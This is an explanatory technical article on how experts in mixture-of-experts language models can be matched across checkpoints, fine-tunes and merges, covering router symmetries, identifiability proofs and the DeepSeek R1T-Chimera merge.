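# Matching experts between versions of a mixture-of-experts model

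## What an expert's number means

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network whose layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts. It runs only a few of them on any one input. Many large language models now have this design because it lets them hold far more parameters than they use at each step. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes an open model with 6.9 billion parameters that uses only about 1.3 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of one).

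Researchers refer to each expert by its number. OLMoE, for example, has 64 experts in each of its sixteen layers, numbered 0 to 63, and expert 43 of layer 7 receives a lot of geographic terms. The number works well as a name within one model, but is less clear when there is a second version, such as a later save from the same training, a copy fine-tuned on medical texts, or a similar model trained from scratch. Whether expert 43 in the second version is the same expert depends on how the two versions are related and on what "the same" means.

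### One layer, written out

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, represents each token as a vector, the hidden state $h$, and updates it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information between tokens, then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that network with $N$ experts and a router that picks which ones to run.

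The router is normally just a matrix with one row per expert. In the notation of Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, slightly simplified, the score of expert $i$ is the product of its router row $r_i$ with the hidden state:

$$s_i = r_i \cdot h$$

The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Call that set $T$. A softmax turns their scores into positive gate weights that add up to one, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts compute:

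$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} w_i \, E_i(h)$$

The softmax above runs over the selected experts only, as in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2025). OLMoE applies it to all 64 scores and uses the eight largest results without rescaling them, so its gate weights add up to less than one. The number of experts also varies between models. *Router Prior Bias* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses Moonlight-16B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which select 6 of 64 experts per token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which selects 8 of 128.

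The first two of those also have two shared experts per layer, which process every token whatever the scores are. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, write such a layer with a second sum that has no gate weights:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} w_i \, E_i(h) + \sum_{m} E^{\text{shared}}_m(h)$$

OLMoE has no shared expert, so all of its experts are routed experts, the kind that a token may or may not reach.

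Each expert is itself a small feed-forward network, in current models usually a gated one. Wang, Li and Li (2026), in *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning*, give the standard form with three matrices, gate, up and down. With $h$ as a column vector it reads:

$$E_i(h) = W_i^{\text{down}} \left( \text{SiLU}(W_i^{\text{gate}} h) \odot (W_i^{\text{up}} h) \right)$$

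The gate and up matrices each turn $h$ into a list of intermediate values. SiLU, which multiplies a number by its own logistic sigmoid, leaves large positive gate values almost as they are and pushes strongly negative ones towards zero. The symbol $\odot$ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry, and the down matrix maps the product back to the size of $h$. Each entry in the intermediate list is a hidden unit, or neuron, of the expert.

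Selection also affects learning, because a token contributes no direct gradient to the weights of an expert that the router did not pick for it, as Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Router Drift Control*. What an expert learns therefore depends largely on the tokens routed to it during training.

### Swapping two experts

These formulas don't depend on the value of $i$, which marks where a network and its router row are stored in the model's weights. A layer with two experts is enough to show this.

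In this example, both experts run on every token ($k = 2$), and the token is $h = (2, 1)$. The router row at position 1 is $(1, 0)$ and the row at position 2 is $(0, 1)$, so the scores are 2 and 1 and the gate weights are 0.73 and 0.27. For this token, network A at position 1 outputs $(10, 0)$ and network B at position 2 outputs $(0, 10)$.

| Arrangement | Scores at positions 1, 2 | Gate weights | Networks at positions 1, 2 | Output |
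|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1 | 0.73, 0.27 | A, B | (7.3, 2.7) |
| Networks and router rows swapped | 1, 2 | 0.27, 0.73 | B, A | (7.3, 2.7) |
| Only the networks swapped | 2, 1 | 0.73, 0.27 | B, A | (2.7, 7.3) |

The output doesn't change if the networks move together with their router rows, because A still gets the weight 0.73. But if only the networks move, A gets the weight meant for B. With $k = 1$, the token then goes to the wrong network, and the output is $(0, 10)$ instead of $(10, 0)$.

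Tran and colleagues prove more generally that reordering a layer's experts in any way, along with their router rows, leaves the output unchanged. This is one of several such symmetries. An expert's number can affect the output only when scores tie, because their selection rule then picks the lower-numbered expert. As long as no two experts have identical router parameters, ties occur only on thin boundaries between inputs and can be ignored for most purposes.

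Experts could also be renumbered in practice. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that putting experts that often activate together on the same device could reduce communication between machines. A conversion script that did this by reordering the stored experts would change their numbers without changing the model's behaviour.

### How two versions can be related

The simplest relation between versions is between checkpoints, the saved states of a single training run. OLMoE's developers released one for every 5,000 steps. The next simplest is between a base model and its fine-tune, which is the finished base model trained further on narrower data. OLMoE's instruction-following version went through two such rounds, one on example answers and one on preferences between answers. In both cases training changes the weights in place, so the expert at position 43 in the later version developed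 from the expert at position 43 in the earlier one, unless someone reordered the file in between.

Two mixtures can be related in a third way, by descending from the same dense model, which has a single feed-forward network per layer. Sparse upcycling turns a dense model into a mixture by copying that network into the expert positions and continuing to train. In the plain version of the method, every expert in a layer starts as a copy of the same network, so shared ancestry gives no reason to pair expert 3 of one model with expert 3 of the other rather than with expert 5. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Mixtral-8x7B was upcycled from the dense model Mistral, and that this is why its experts specialise so little by subject.

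In the last case, the two models come from separate runs that begin from different random weights, so their experts at position 43 have nothing in common at the start.

A release name does not always show how two versions of a model are related. A second OLMoE, released in January 2025, used the same data mix as the first for the main stage of training and a different one for the final stage. The two models could therefore be branches of one run or the products of separate runs, a difference that matters a great deal for matching experts.

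### Five things "the same expert" can mean

1. *Same index.* The two experts sit at the same position in the same layer. This takes no effort to check. It is worth as much as one's grounds for believing that nothing has changed the order.

2. *Same descent.* Training or copying turned one expert into the other, or both come from one earlier expert. This is a fact about history, so the evidence for it is mainly a record of how somebody made the models. Pairing experts on this ground is a match by descent.

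3. *Same weights up to symmetry.* The gate, up and down matrices agree once one allows for the order of the hidden units, which is as arbitrary as the order of the experts. One can also demand that the router rows agree. That is a separate requirement, and a claim of sameness should mention whether it includes it.

4. *Same tokens.* Given the same texts, the two routers send the same token occurrences to the two experts. It has to be occurrences, in context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran the word "apple" through the model gpt-oss-20b in an everyday sentence and in a programming one. The selected experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones.

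5. *Same function.* The two experts give the same output for the same hidden state. One can ask for this on every possible input or only on the inputs that actually reach the expert. Tran and colleagues note that the layer's output puts no constraint on what an expert would compute for tokens that it never gets, so the weaker demand is often the sensible one.

The last three are matters of degree, and pairing experts because they score well on one of them is a match by resemblance. Exactly equal weights guarantee an equal function, and I know of no other guarantee in the list that holds without extra assumptions. Agreement on a single input shows very little about whether two experts match. Jin and colleagues construct two experts that give identical outputs for one input and have equal gate weights there. Swapping them doesn't change the model's predictions for that token, but a training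 step would update a different set of weights.

Ordinary fine-tuning can change the share of tokens an expert receives even when the expert's own weights stay the same. Wang, Li and Li fine-tuned Mixtral on programming tasks and OLMoE on clinical guidelines, with the routers frozen. They trained small add-on matrices in the attention blocks only, in the experts only, or in both, and compared each expert's share of tokens before and after. Training the attention blocks alone changed those shares more than training the experts alone did. In Mixtral, the changes were concentrated in the first four and last eight of 32 layers.

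In the attention-only case nobody touched an expert or a router row. Index, descent, weights and function are all exactly what they were, and the tokens are different. The mechanism is visible in the score formula: $r_i$ stays fixed, but attention feeds it another $h$. (Shares are a blunt instrument, to be fair. A changed share shows that some tokens went elsewhere, whereas an unchanged one could hide any number of tokens trading places.)

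An expert's function can also change while the tokens routed to it change relatively little. For example, a fine-tuning method proposed by He and colleagues changes the outputs of the mixture layers more than ordinary fine-tuning does, by their account, without heavily disturbing the router.

### What presupposes a match

Anyone who compares routing logs from two versions has already matched the experts, usually by index and without comment. A common measure is the overlap between the sets $T_A(t)$ and $T_B(t)$ that versions A and B select for token $t$, averaged over $M$ tokens:

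$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{t=1}^{M} \frac{|T_A(t) \cap T_B(t)|}{k}$$

Muennighoff and colleagues use the overlap formula to compare checkpoints, and Lee and colleagues use it to compare a base model with its fine-tunes. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), which introduces a reinforcement-learning method, reports a related count for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. After each gradient update, roughly 10% of the experts activated for the same response changed. The overlap formula matches experts by number, so randomly shuffling the experts of one OLMoE checkpoint, along with their router rows, lowers its expected overlap with the original from 100% to 12.5%, the value for random routing, even though the model works as before.

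Summaries of usage also depend on how the experts are numbered. Jin and colleagues compute each expert's share of all selections in a response, once for the version that generated it and once for the version in training, and take half the sum of the absolute differences. If two experts have shares of 0.7 and 0.3 and a renumbered copy has 0.3 and 0.7, the measured drift is 0.4 even though only the numbering has changed. Only quantities that pool all experts avoid this problem, such as the load-balancing loss, which measures how unevenly a layer spreads its tokens. In OLMoE, this loss fell from 12.22 before instruction tuning to 12.16 after it, measured on the tuning data. These figures can be compared without matching experts, but because they pool all experts, they cannot show whether one expert has taken over another's share.

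Some methods feed old expert numbers into a newer model. In routing replay, which *PR2* (2026) describes and tries to improve on, the training step reuses the routes that an older snapshot selected. A wrong match would send tokens through the wrong networks. The practice is reasonable because the two versions are close checkpoints of the same run.

The order of the experts also matters when combining models. Suppose we average the weights of the two-expert layer from above, position by position, with those of its fully swapped twin. The two layers compute the same thing, but in their average both router rows become $(0.5, 0.5)$, so every token gets two equal scores, and both positions hold the same average of A and B. Undoing the swap before averaging gives back the original layer. Tran and colleagues look for such reorderings between independently trained models, where nobody knows the right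 one in advance.

An expert's number may also come with an interpretation of what the expert does. In layer 7 of OLMoE, expert 3 receives many words for family members, and expert 27 receives many characters from non-Latin scripts. A reader may want to carry such labels over to the fine-tuned version. *TEXAS* (2026) does something similar in its training method. It first identifies "task experts" and then, during fine-tuning, puts extra weight on answer tokens in selected examples whenever their current route includes one of those experts. Reusing labels in this way assumes that each number still refers to the descendant of the expert that was labeled, which is safe if nobody has reordered the experts in the fine-tuned version. It also assumes that the descendant still receives the same kind of token and does the same thing with it, which has to be checked in the new version.

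## Which reorderings leave the model unchanged

Swapping the two experts of the small layer above, together with their router rows, did not change the layer's output. Other changes also leave a layer's output the same, and anyone comparing experts across versions has to allow for all of them. If the known changes are the only ones, two layers with equal outputs must contain the same experts in some order, so a correct match exists.

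### A permutation and a shift

Tran and colleagues describe the family for a router whose scores include a bias, $s_i = r_i \cdot h + b_i$. One may put the experts in any order $\pi$, as long as each router row and bias moves along with its network. One may also add a single vector $c$ to every router row and a single number $\beta$ to every bias. Position $i$ of the changed layer then holds:

$$r'_i = r_{\pi(i)} + c, \qquad b'_i = b_{\pi(i)} + \beta, \qquad E'_i = E_{\pi(i)}$$

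The addition changes every score by the same amount, $c \cdot h + \beta$. The ranking of the experts doesn't change, so the router selects the same ones. The gate weights don't change either, because the factor $e^{c \cdot h + \beta}$ cancels between the numerator and denominator of the softmax. For example, adding $(5, -3)$ to both router rows of the two-expert layer turns the scores 2 and 1 into 9 and 8 but leaves the gate weights at 0.73 and 0.27. The same is true of OLMoE, which takes its softmax over all 64 scores.

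These changes form a mathematical group, because applying two in a row gives another change of the same kind and every change has an inverse. For 64 experts, the group includes 64! expert permutations, about $10^{89}$. The shift is continuous, since $c$ can be any vector with the same dimension as $h$.

Only the permutation affects which experts match. The shift can make the router rows of two identical experts look far apart, because every row in one model contains an extra $c$. Subtracting the average row from each row removes the problem. This step isn't needed before averaging two models' weights. Tran and colleagues show that shifting one of the models only shifts the average, which doesn't change what the averaged model computes.

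### From equal outputs to equal experts

Tran and colleagues also prove the converse under certain conditions. Their first theorem covers dense gating, where every expert runs on every token. It assumes that within each layer, no two experts compute the same function and no two pairs of router rows have the same difference. If two such layers give the same output for every possible $h$, they have the same number of experts, and a permutation and a shift turn one router into the other. The experts paired by this permutation agree on every input.

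The second theorem covers sparse gating with $k \geq 2$ and requires more than the first. Any two experts in a layer must be "strongly distinct", meaning that they don't agree throughout any region of inputs, however small. The differences between consecutive router rows must also be linearly independent. The conclusion is the same, except that paired experts need to agree only on the inputs for which the router selects them.

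The proof for dense gating runs roughly as follows.

1. Write both outputs as fractions, set them equal and multiply by both denominators. This gives one equation with a term for every pair of experts across the two layers:

$$\sum_{i} \sum_{j} e^{(r_i + r'_j) \cdot h + b_i + b'_j} \left( E_i(h) - E'_j(h) \right) = 0$$

2. Restrict attention to a small region of inputs. The proof assumes that the experts use ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Such a network consists of flat pieces, so within a small enough region each expert is just a matrix times $h$ plus a constant. The equation becomes a sum of exponentials with polynomial coefficients.

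3. A sum of this kind can vanish only if the coefficient of each different exponential vanishes. So if the vector $r_i + r'_j$ comes from one pair $(i, j)$ and no other, then $E_i$ and $E'_j$ must be equal.

4. Number the experts of each layer by how far their router rows reach in some fixed direction, and shift the second layer so that $r'_1 = r_1$. The sum $r_1 + r'_1$ is then the lowest and occurs once, which gives $E_1 = E'_1$. Now suppose that $r_2$ and $r'_2$ differ. The lower of the sums $r_1 + r'_2$ and $r_2 + r'_1$ also occurs only once, so either $E_1 = E'_2$ or $E_2 = E'_1$. In both cases two experts of one layer would compute the same function, which the premises rule out. Hence $r_2 = r'_2$, and the argument continues up the order. A surplus expert in one layer would lead to the same contradiction.

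5. With the rows equal, each sum $r_i + r'_i$ occurs once, so $E_i = E'_i$ for every $i$. The remaining terms force $b_i - b'_i$ to be the same number for all experts.

For sparse gating, Tran and colleagues divide the input space into regions where the selected experts stay the same, and apply the dense theorem to the $k$ experts of each region. Linear independence guarantees that, for any choice of $k$ experts, the router selects exactly those experts for some input. Because these choices overlap, Tran and colleagues can combine the regional shifts into a single one.

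A permutation and a shift preserve the output for experts of any kind. The converse, that only these changes preserve it, depends on step 2 and hence on ReLU. OLMoE's experts use SiLU, which is curved and contains an exponential of its own, so the proof doesn't cover them as it stands, though it would be surprising if trained weights were a counterexample.

### Cases that break the premises

Tran and colleagues treat violations of their premises as coincidences of particular weights rather than consequences of the architecture. That is fair for most of the violations, although some are closer than others to what happens in real models.

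The simplest violation is a pair of identical experts. If networks A and B were copies of each other, swapping them without changing the router rows would leave the model's output the same. Under dense gating, if the copies also had the same router row, one could lower one bias and raise the other so that their combined gate weight stayed the same. No test of function can then determine which copy in one model corresponds to which copy in another. The experts in a freshly upcycled model are identical in this way. While two experts remain nearly identical, they are hard to match correctly, but a mismatch also has little effect.

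A stranger example shows what can go wrong when two pairs of router rows have the same difference. Tran and colleagues take three experts with constant outputs, under dense gating, and a single number $x$ as the input. They leave two of the constants free. Setting these to 1 and 0 gives the following two layers:

| | Scores | Expert outputs |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | $-x,\ \ \ln 3,\ \ x + \ln 2$ | 6, 1, −9 |
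| Second layer | $-x + \ln 2,\ \ \ln 5,\ \ x + \ln 3$ | 6, 0, −9 |

Both layers output $(6 - 9e^x)/(1 + e^x)$, which is −1.5 at $x = 0$. The middle expert always outputs 1 in one layer and 0 in the other, so it has no counterpart. A layer with only two experts, with scores 0 and $x$ and outputs 6 and −9, computes the same function, so the outputs do not determine even the number of experts. The ambiguity arises because the router weights, −1, 0 and 1, are equally spaced. (Tran and colleagues state the condition only for pairs with $i < j$. Listing the same experts in the order 0, −1, 1 would satisfy it as written, so it must be read as covering both directions.) Trained router rows with thousands of entries will practically never have exactly equal differences.

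Their example for sparse gating has four experts, of which the router selects two. Both layers use the same four networks in the same order, but the scores are $(-2x, -x, x, 2x)$ in one layer and $(-3x, -2x, 2x, 3x)$ in the other. At $x = 1$, both routers select experts 3 and 4, whose scores differ by 1 in each layer, so the gate weights are 0.27 and 0.73 in both. For negative $x$, the same happens with experts 2 and 1. The two layers agree everywhere except possibly at the tie at $x = 0$. However, no permutation with a common shift turns one router into the other, because a common shift would preserve the gaps between neighbouring router weights, which are 1, 2, 1 in the first layer and 1, 4, 1 in the second.

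Experts 1 and 2 received one shift and experts 3 and 4 another. This has no effect because the router never selects an expert from each pair for the same token. Pairing the experts by index is still correct, so the example would mislead only someone who compared the router rows. In a large model there are far fewer experts than entries in $h$, so the differences between router rows are almost always linearly independent, and for any combination of experts there is some $h$ that makes the router select it. But the theorem covers all vectors $h$, including those that no text produces. If the router never selects two sets of experts together on real tokens, those tokens only loosely constrain the relative shift between the sets. This is less of a problem in OLMoE, because each gate weight depends on all 64 scores.

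In top-1 routing, the softmax over the single selected expert is always 1, so multiplying every router row and bias by the same positive number also leaves the model unchanged. For example, router rows of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ give the same output as $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$. Tran and colleagues exclude top-1 routing from their theorem. Scaling does change the output of a top-1 layer that computes its gate weight from all the scores, because scaling up the scores increases the selected expert's weight.

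Finally, some experts differ only on tokens they never receive. For example, the ReLU function, which returns $x$ for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, agrees with the constant 0 on every negative input. If a router sends an expert only negative inputs, the two functions give the same outputs, which is why the sparse theorem guarantees agreement only on selected inputs. SiLU experts are analytic functions, so two of them that agree throughout any region agree everywhere. But a test corpus produces only a finite number of hidden states, so two SiLU experts can match on every token in it and still differ on other tokens.

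### What current routers allow

The theorems concern a plain softmax router. Several recent designs keep the permutations and lose the shift, or keep only some of the permutations.

Adding the same constant to every expert's score leaves the gate weights of a softmax router unchanged, but it can change those of a sigmoid router. Nguyen, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *On DeepSeekMoE*, contrast DeepSeek-V2's softmax with DeepSeek-V3's router, which passes each score through a sigmoid and divides by the sum of the results. With the sigmoid router, scores of 2 and 1 give gate weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Adding 7 to both scores pushes both sigmoids close to 1, so the gate weights become almost equal. The experts keep their ranking because the sigmoid is an increasing function, but the model's output changes. (If all the scores stay strongly negative, the sigmoid is close to an exponential and the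 shift has little effect.) Because the average router row can affect the output of such a model, one should compare its router rows without subtracting that average.

DeepSeek-V3 also has a balancing bias for each expert. Training raises the bias for experts that receive too few tokens and lowers it for those that receive too many. The router adds the bias to an expert's score when it selects experts, but ignores it when it computes the gate weights. A permutation has to move each bias along with its expert. Suppose experts A and B have scores of 2 and 1 and balancing biases of 0 and 1.5, and the router selects one expert. It selects B, whose total is 2.5 against 2 for A. If the networks and router rows are swapped but the biases are not, the totals become 1 for B and 3.5 for A, and the router selects A instead. A conversion script can easily make this mistake if the file stores the biases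 separately from the router's weights. Adding the same constant to all the balancing biases leaves the model unchanged, because they affect only the ranking.

Under group-limited routing, most permutations of the experts change the model. DeepSeek-V3 divides the 256 routed experts of a layer into 8 groups of 32 by position. For each token, the router first selects some of the groups and then selects experts within them. Suppose there are four experts in two groups, with scores of 5 and 1 in the first group and 4 and 3 in the second, and the router keeps the group with the higher sum. It selects the second group, by 7 to 6. If experts 1 and 3 swap positions along with their router rows, the sums become 5 and 8, and the token goes to the original experts 1 and 4 instead of 3 and 4.

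A permissible permutation can reorder the experts inside each group and reorder the groups as wholes. The numbers of permutations with and without this restriction are:

$$(32!)^8 \times 8! \approx 9 \times 10^{287} \qquad \text{against} \qquad 256! \approx 9 \times 10^{506}$$

About one permutation in $10^{219}$ keeps the experts in each group together. This restriction applies to rearranging a working model. Two separately trained models might well have similar experts in groups that don't correspond, and a researcher can record those matches, but rearranging one model to follow them would change what it computes.

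The experts in each layer can be permuted independently of those in other layers. A layer combines its experts' outputs into one sum, using the gate weights, before adding the result to the trunk, the running vector that all layers read from and write to. Reordering the experts of layer 7 therefore requires no adjustment in layer 8. For OLMoE's sixteen layers, this makes $(64!)^{16}$ equivalent arrangements, or about $10^{1425}$. Because the orderings are independent, expert 43 of layer 7 has no special connection with expert 43 of layer 8, and a correct match in one layer doesn't help match the experts in the next.

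### Symmetries inside an expert

Two identical experts may still have weight matrices that look different. The reason is easiest to see when one writes the gated expert as a sum over its hidden units. Let $g_m$ and $u_m$ be the rows of the gate and up matrices that belong to unit $m$, and $d_m$ its column of the down matrix:

$$E(h) = \sum_m \text{SiLU}(g_m \cdot h) \, (u_m \cdot h) \, d_m$$

An expert's output is a sum over its hidden units, so the units can be listed in any order, provided that the gate row, the up row and the down column of each unit move together. Such a reordering is called a neuron permutation, and an expert with a thousand hidden units has about $10^{2567}$ of them. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, describe the same symmetry for the older kind of feed-forward layer with two matrices, where a permutation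 matrix multiplies the first and its inverse multiplies the second. Lamaakal (2026), in *Motion-Compensated Weight Compression*, reorders units so that successive layers of a network resemble each other, then stores mainly the differences between layers, which take up less space.

Multiplying $u_m$ by any nonzero number $a$ and dividing $d_m$ by $a$ also leaves the term unchanged. For example, an up row of $(4, 0)$ with a down column of $(1, 1)$ does the same as $(-2, 0)$ with $(-2, -2)$. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, pushes the row and column towards equal length but does not determine their signs. The gate row cannot be rescaled in this way, because scaling the input to SiLU does not scale its output by the same factor. SiLU(2) is 1.76, while twice SiLU(1) is 1.46. In an older layer with ReLU, the row that feeds the unit can be rescaled, but only by a positive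 factor.

With these two freedoms, "the same weights up to symmetry" has an exact meaning for gated experts. Two experts qualify if there is a permutation matrix $P$ and a diagonal matrix $D$ without zeros on its diagonal such that:

$$W'^{\text{gate}} = P \, W^{\text{gate}}, \qquad W'^{\text{up}} = P D \, W^{\text{up}}, \qquad W'^{\text{down}} = W^{\text{down}} D^{-1} P^{\top}$$

Units can't move from one routed expert to another, since the two have different gate weights. Shared experts can exchange units freely, because each has a weight of one in the output and together they compute a single sum over all their units. The numbering of the shared experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite therefore means even less than that of its routed experts, and it makes more sense to compare the shared experts as one wide network.

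### Two trunks in different coordinates

So far we have assumed that both versions use the same coordinates for the hidden state. This is a good approximation for a checkpoint and its successor, because training adjusts one set of weights in small steps, but it may not hold for two models from separate runs.

Theus and colleagues explain how the freedom arises. Many transformers normalise the trunk's vector with RMSNorm, which divides it by a measure of its length, before each layer reads it. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length. So one can rotate the trunk's vector by an orthogonal matrix $O$, adjust every matrix that reads from the trunk or writes to it, and get the same model. One first has to fold the norm's learned factors, one per coordinate, into the matrices that follow. Theus and colleagues show that LayerNorm, the older alternative, can be rewritten as an RMSNorm with extra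 linear steps, so the same applies there. For a mixture-of-experts layer the adjustment is:

$$r_i \to O \, r_i, \qquad W_i^{\text{gate}} \to W_i^{\text{gate}} O^{\top}, \qquad W_i^{\text{up}} \to W_i^{\text{up}} O^{\top}, \qquad W_i^{\text{down}} \to O \, W_i^{\text{down}}$$

In the two-expert layer, a quarter turn takes the token $(2, 1)$ to $(-1, 2)$. A's router row goes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, and B's from $(0, 1)$ to $(-1, 0)$. The scores are still 2 and 1, but A's new row is the same as B's old one, so comparing router rows directly would pair the new A with the old B.

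All layers share one trunk, so a single rotation applies to the whole model, whereas each layer has its own permutation. The rotation also preserves the angles between a model's own router rows. Both facts make the problem more tractable, and Theus and colleagues estimate the rotation between two models directly from the weights along the trunk. They found that reordering units alone often wasn't enough to interpolate well between separately trained transformers. An optimiser that treats each coordinate separately might favour some rotations over others, but nothing would determine which coordinate carries which information. Tran and colleagues avoid the issue in their interpolation experiments by training only the mixture layers, inside a transformer that the models share.

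### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians dealt with arbitrary numbering long before language models existed. A mixture model describes data as coming from several sources, for example heights from two bell curves with means of 160 and 175 centimetres. Swapping the numbers assigned to the curves leaves the description of the data unchanged, which is known as label switching. It causes trouble when an algorithm samples many plausible parameter values and swaps the labels between samples, because the average for each curve then comes out near 167.5 centimetres, where neither curve is centred. Averaging a layer with its swapped copy went wrong for the same reason.

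A model is called identifiable if different parameter values always imply different distributions of the data. Jiang and Tanner (1999), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures-of-Experts*, studied mixtures of simple regression models with softmax gates. They found the same two freedoms, the permutation of the experts and the shift of the gating parameters. They proved that, under certain conditions, fixing the order of the experts and the values of one expert's gating parameters makes the model identifiable. Nguyen and colleagues fix the shift in the same way, by setting the last gating vector and its bias to zero. Tran and colleagues add neural-network experts and top-$k$ selection.

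Sorting experts into a fixed order works well in a proof but poorly for matching them across versions of a language model. Sorting by the first entry of each expert's router row, for example, would let two experts with nearly equal entries swap places after a little more training, and a rotation of the trunk would scramble the order. Comparing the experts themselves avoids this dependence on a single arbitrary number.

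Identifiability also assumes that the two functions are exactly equal, but real models compute functions that are at best close. Nguyen and colleagues work out how fast the experts of a fitted mixture approach the true ones as the data grow, in an idealised setting with Gaussian noise and more fitted experts than true ones. Under softmax gating, halving the error in the model's predicted distribution takes only about four times the data. Halving the error in the experts can take much more. For routed experts with one hidden layer and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, it can take sixteen times the data if several fitted experts share the role of one true expert. For linear experts, it takes about 4,000 times the data when three share the role. Real language models fit none of these assumptions exactly, but two of them could plausibly produce nearly the same outputs while their experts are still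 far apart.

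## Checkpoints and fine-tunes of one model

If two models can produce nearly the same outputs with quite different experts, outputs alone are a weak basis for matching. Checkpoints and fine-tunes offer another kind of evidence, which is their history. The argument from descent concludes that expert $k$ in one version developed from expert $k$ in the other, or that both developed from expert $k$ of a common ancestor. It has four premises:

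1. The later version started from the earlier version's weights, or both started from the same file.
2. Training changes weights in place.
3. The training code did not copy, reset or move any experts along the way.
4. No other software reordered the experts in either file.

Premise 2 follows from how optimisers work. Let $\theta_k$ stand for all the weights at position $k$, including the router row. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ does this:

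$$\theta_k^{(t+1)} = \theta_k^{(t)} - \eta \, u_k^{(t)}$$

The update $u_k$ depends on the whole model, because gradients pass through every layer, but the optimiser adds it to the weights already at position $k$. Optimisers such as Adam also keep their running averages of past gradients in fixed positions. The conclusion therefore holds after one step and, by repetition, after any number of steps.

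The other premises are about what people and programs did. Release notes usually show whether the first holds, and the training code shows whether the third does. The third would fail if the training method re-initialises neglected experts. Premise 4 is harder to check, since few people document every conversion of a file, but accidental reorderings tend to be noticeable. Model files commonly store a layer's router as one matrix, separate from the experts, so a script that reorders the experts but not the router's rows produces a broken model. A reordering goes unnoticed only if it changes both in the same way.

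### What descent leaves open

Descent alone guarantees nothing about tokens or function. What it offers is continuity, since a small change in the weights makes a small change in the scores and outputs. For tokens this can be made exact. Suppose that between two checkpoints none of a token's scores moves by more than $\varepsilon$. Each selected expert's score falls by at most $\varepsilon$ and each rejected expert's score rises by at most $\varepsilon$, so the token keeps all its experts if

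$$s_{(k)} - s_{(k+1)} > 2\varepsilon$$

where $s_{(k)}$ is the lowest score that the router selected and $s_{(k+1)}$ the highest that it rejected. Tokens with a narrow gap can change experts after very little training. If the eighth expert scores 1.30 and the ninth 1.28, shifts of slightly more than 0.01 in opposite directions are enough.

A score can move in two ways. Writing $r$ and $h$ for the old router row and hidden state and $r'$ and $h'$ for the new ones, the change is:

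$$r' \cdot h' - r \cdot h = (r' - r) \cdot h' + r \cdot (h' - h)$$

The first term comes from training the router, and the second from training everything below it. Freezing the router removes only the first term, so Wang, Li and Li could still change experts' token shares by training only attention.

An expert's function has no comparable margin protecting it from change. The expert's output changes gradually as its weights do, and enough small changes can add up to a very different function. Measurement is needed to determine how far experts in a later checkpoint or fine-tune keep their original tokens and functions.

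### R1's experts behind another model's router

*Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025), from the consulting company TNG, reports an unusually large test of matching by index. The test combined two DeepSeek models without further training. One was R1, released in January 2025, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The other was V3-0324, released in March 2025, which answers more concisely. Both descend from DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, so by the argument from descent, experts with the same index should correspond.

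The models have 671 billion parameters and 61 layers. The first three layers are dense and the other 58 have 256 routed experts each, of which the router selects eight per token. That makes 14,848 pairs of routed experts. Klagges and colleagues went through the 91,991 weight tensors in the files one at a time and combined those in corresponding places:

$$W^{*} = (1 - \lambda) \, W^{\text{V3-0324}} + \lambda \, W^{\text{R1}}$$

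At $\lambda = 0$ the result is V3-0324's tensor and at $\lambda = 1$ it is R1's. In some runs they applied the formula to every tensor. In others they applied it only to the routed experts and took everything else from V3-0324, including attention, the shared experts and the router. They could also set a threshold $\delta$ and keep V3-0324's tensor unless the root-mean-square difference between the two versions exceeded $\delta$.

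They tested the resulting models mainly on AIME-2024, a mathematics competition, and MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, and averaged the two into one score. They found no broken or poorly performing models in any of the settings they tried. General ability rose gradually with R1's share.

Other properties changed abruptly. R1 closes its reasoning with a special marker, which V3-0324 does not produce. Klagges and colleagues began each answer with the opening reasoning marker and counted how often the model produced the closing one. Models with an R1 share of at least 0.504 usually did, while those with a smaller share generally did not. The same switch occurred when they merged only the routed experts. Answer length also rose steeply near an equal mix, though less so in the experts-only merges.

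Moving from 0.500 to 0.504, where the output switches, shifts each weight by 0.4% of the distance between the parents, and which expert corresponds to which stays the same throughout. A sharp change in a model's output is therefore poor evidence of a sharp change in its experts.

The most informative case for matching is the extreme one, a model that takes all of R1's routed experts and nothing else from R1. The company released it as DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera. It scored about as well as R1 with about 40% fewer output tokens. Klagges and colleagues also ran it on the coding benchmark BigCodeBench and judged it competitive across the three tests. In late May 2025, one hosting platform was processing close to five billion tokens a day with it, so it evidently worked outside the benchmarks too.

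In the Chimera, row 43 of V3-0324's router determines which tokens go to R1's expert 43. If the two models numbered their experts independently, this pairing would be arbitrary. A random order would leave, on average, only one of a layer's 256 experts in the right place, and the error would recur in 58 layers, so the merged model should fail. The intermediate ratios also test whether the numbering matches, because averaging the weights of two unrelated experts should give a network that performs neither expert's function.

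The Chimera might also work because the experts in a layer are largely interchangeable, in which case their order would not matter. Shuffling R1's routed experts within each layer, leaving V3-0324's router unchanged and running the same benchmarks could settle this. Klagges and colleagues report no such control, although it would need no training. Their threshold experiment shows that R1's experts contribute something, but that could be true in any order. At an equal mix, the score held steady up to a threshold of about 3 on their scale and then declined as fewer of R1's routed experts entered the merge.

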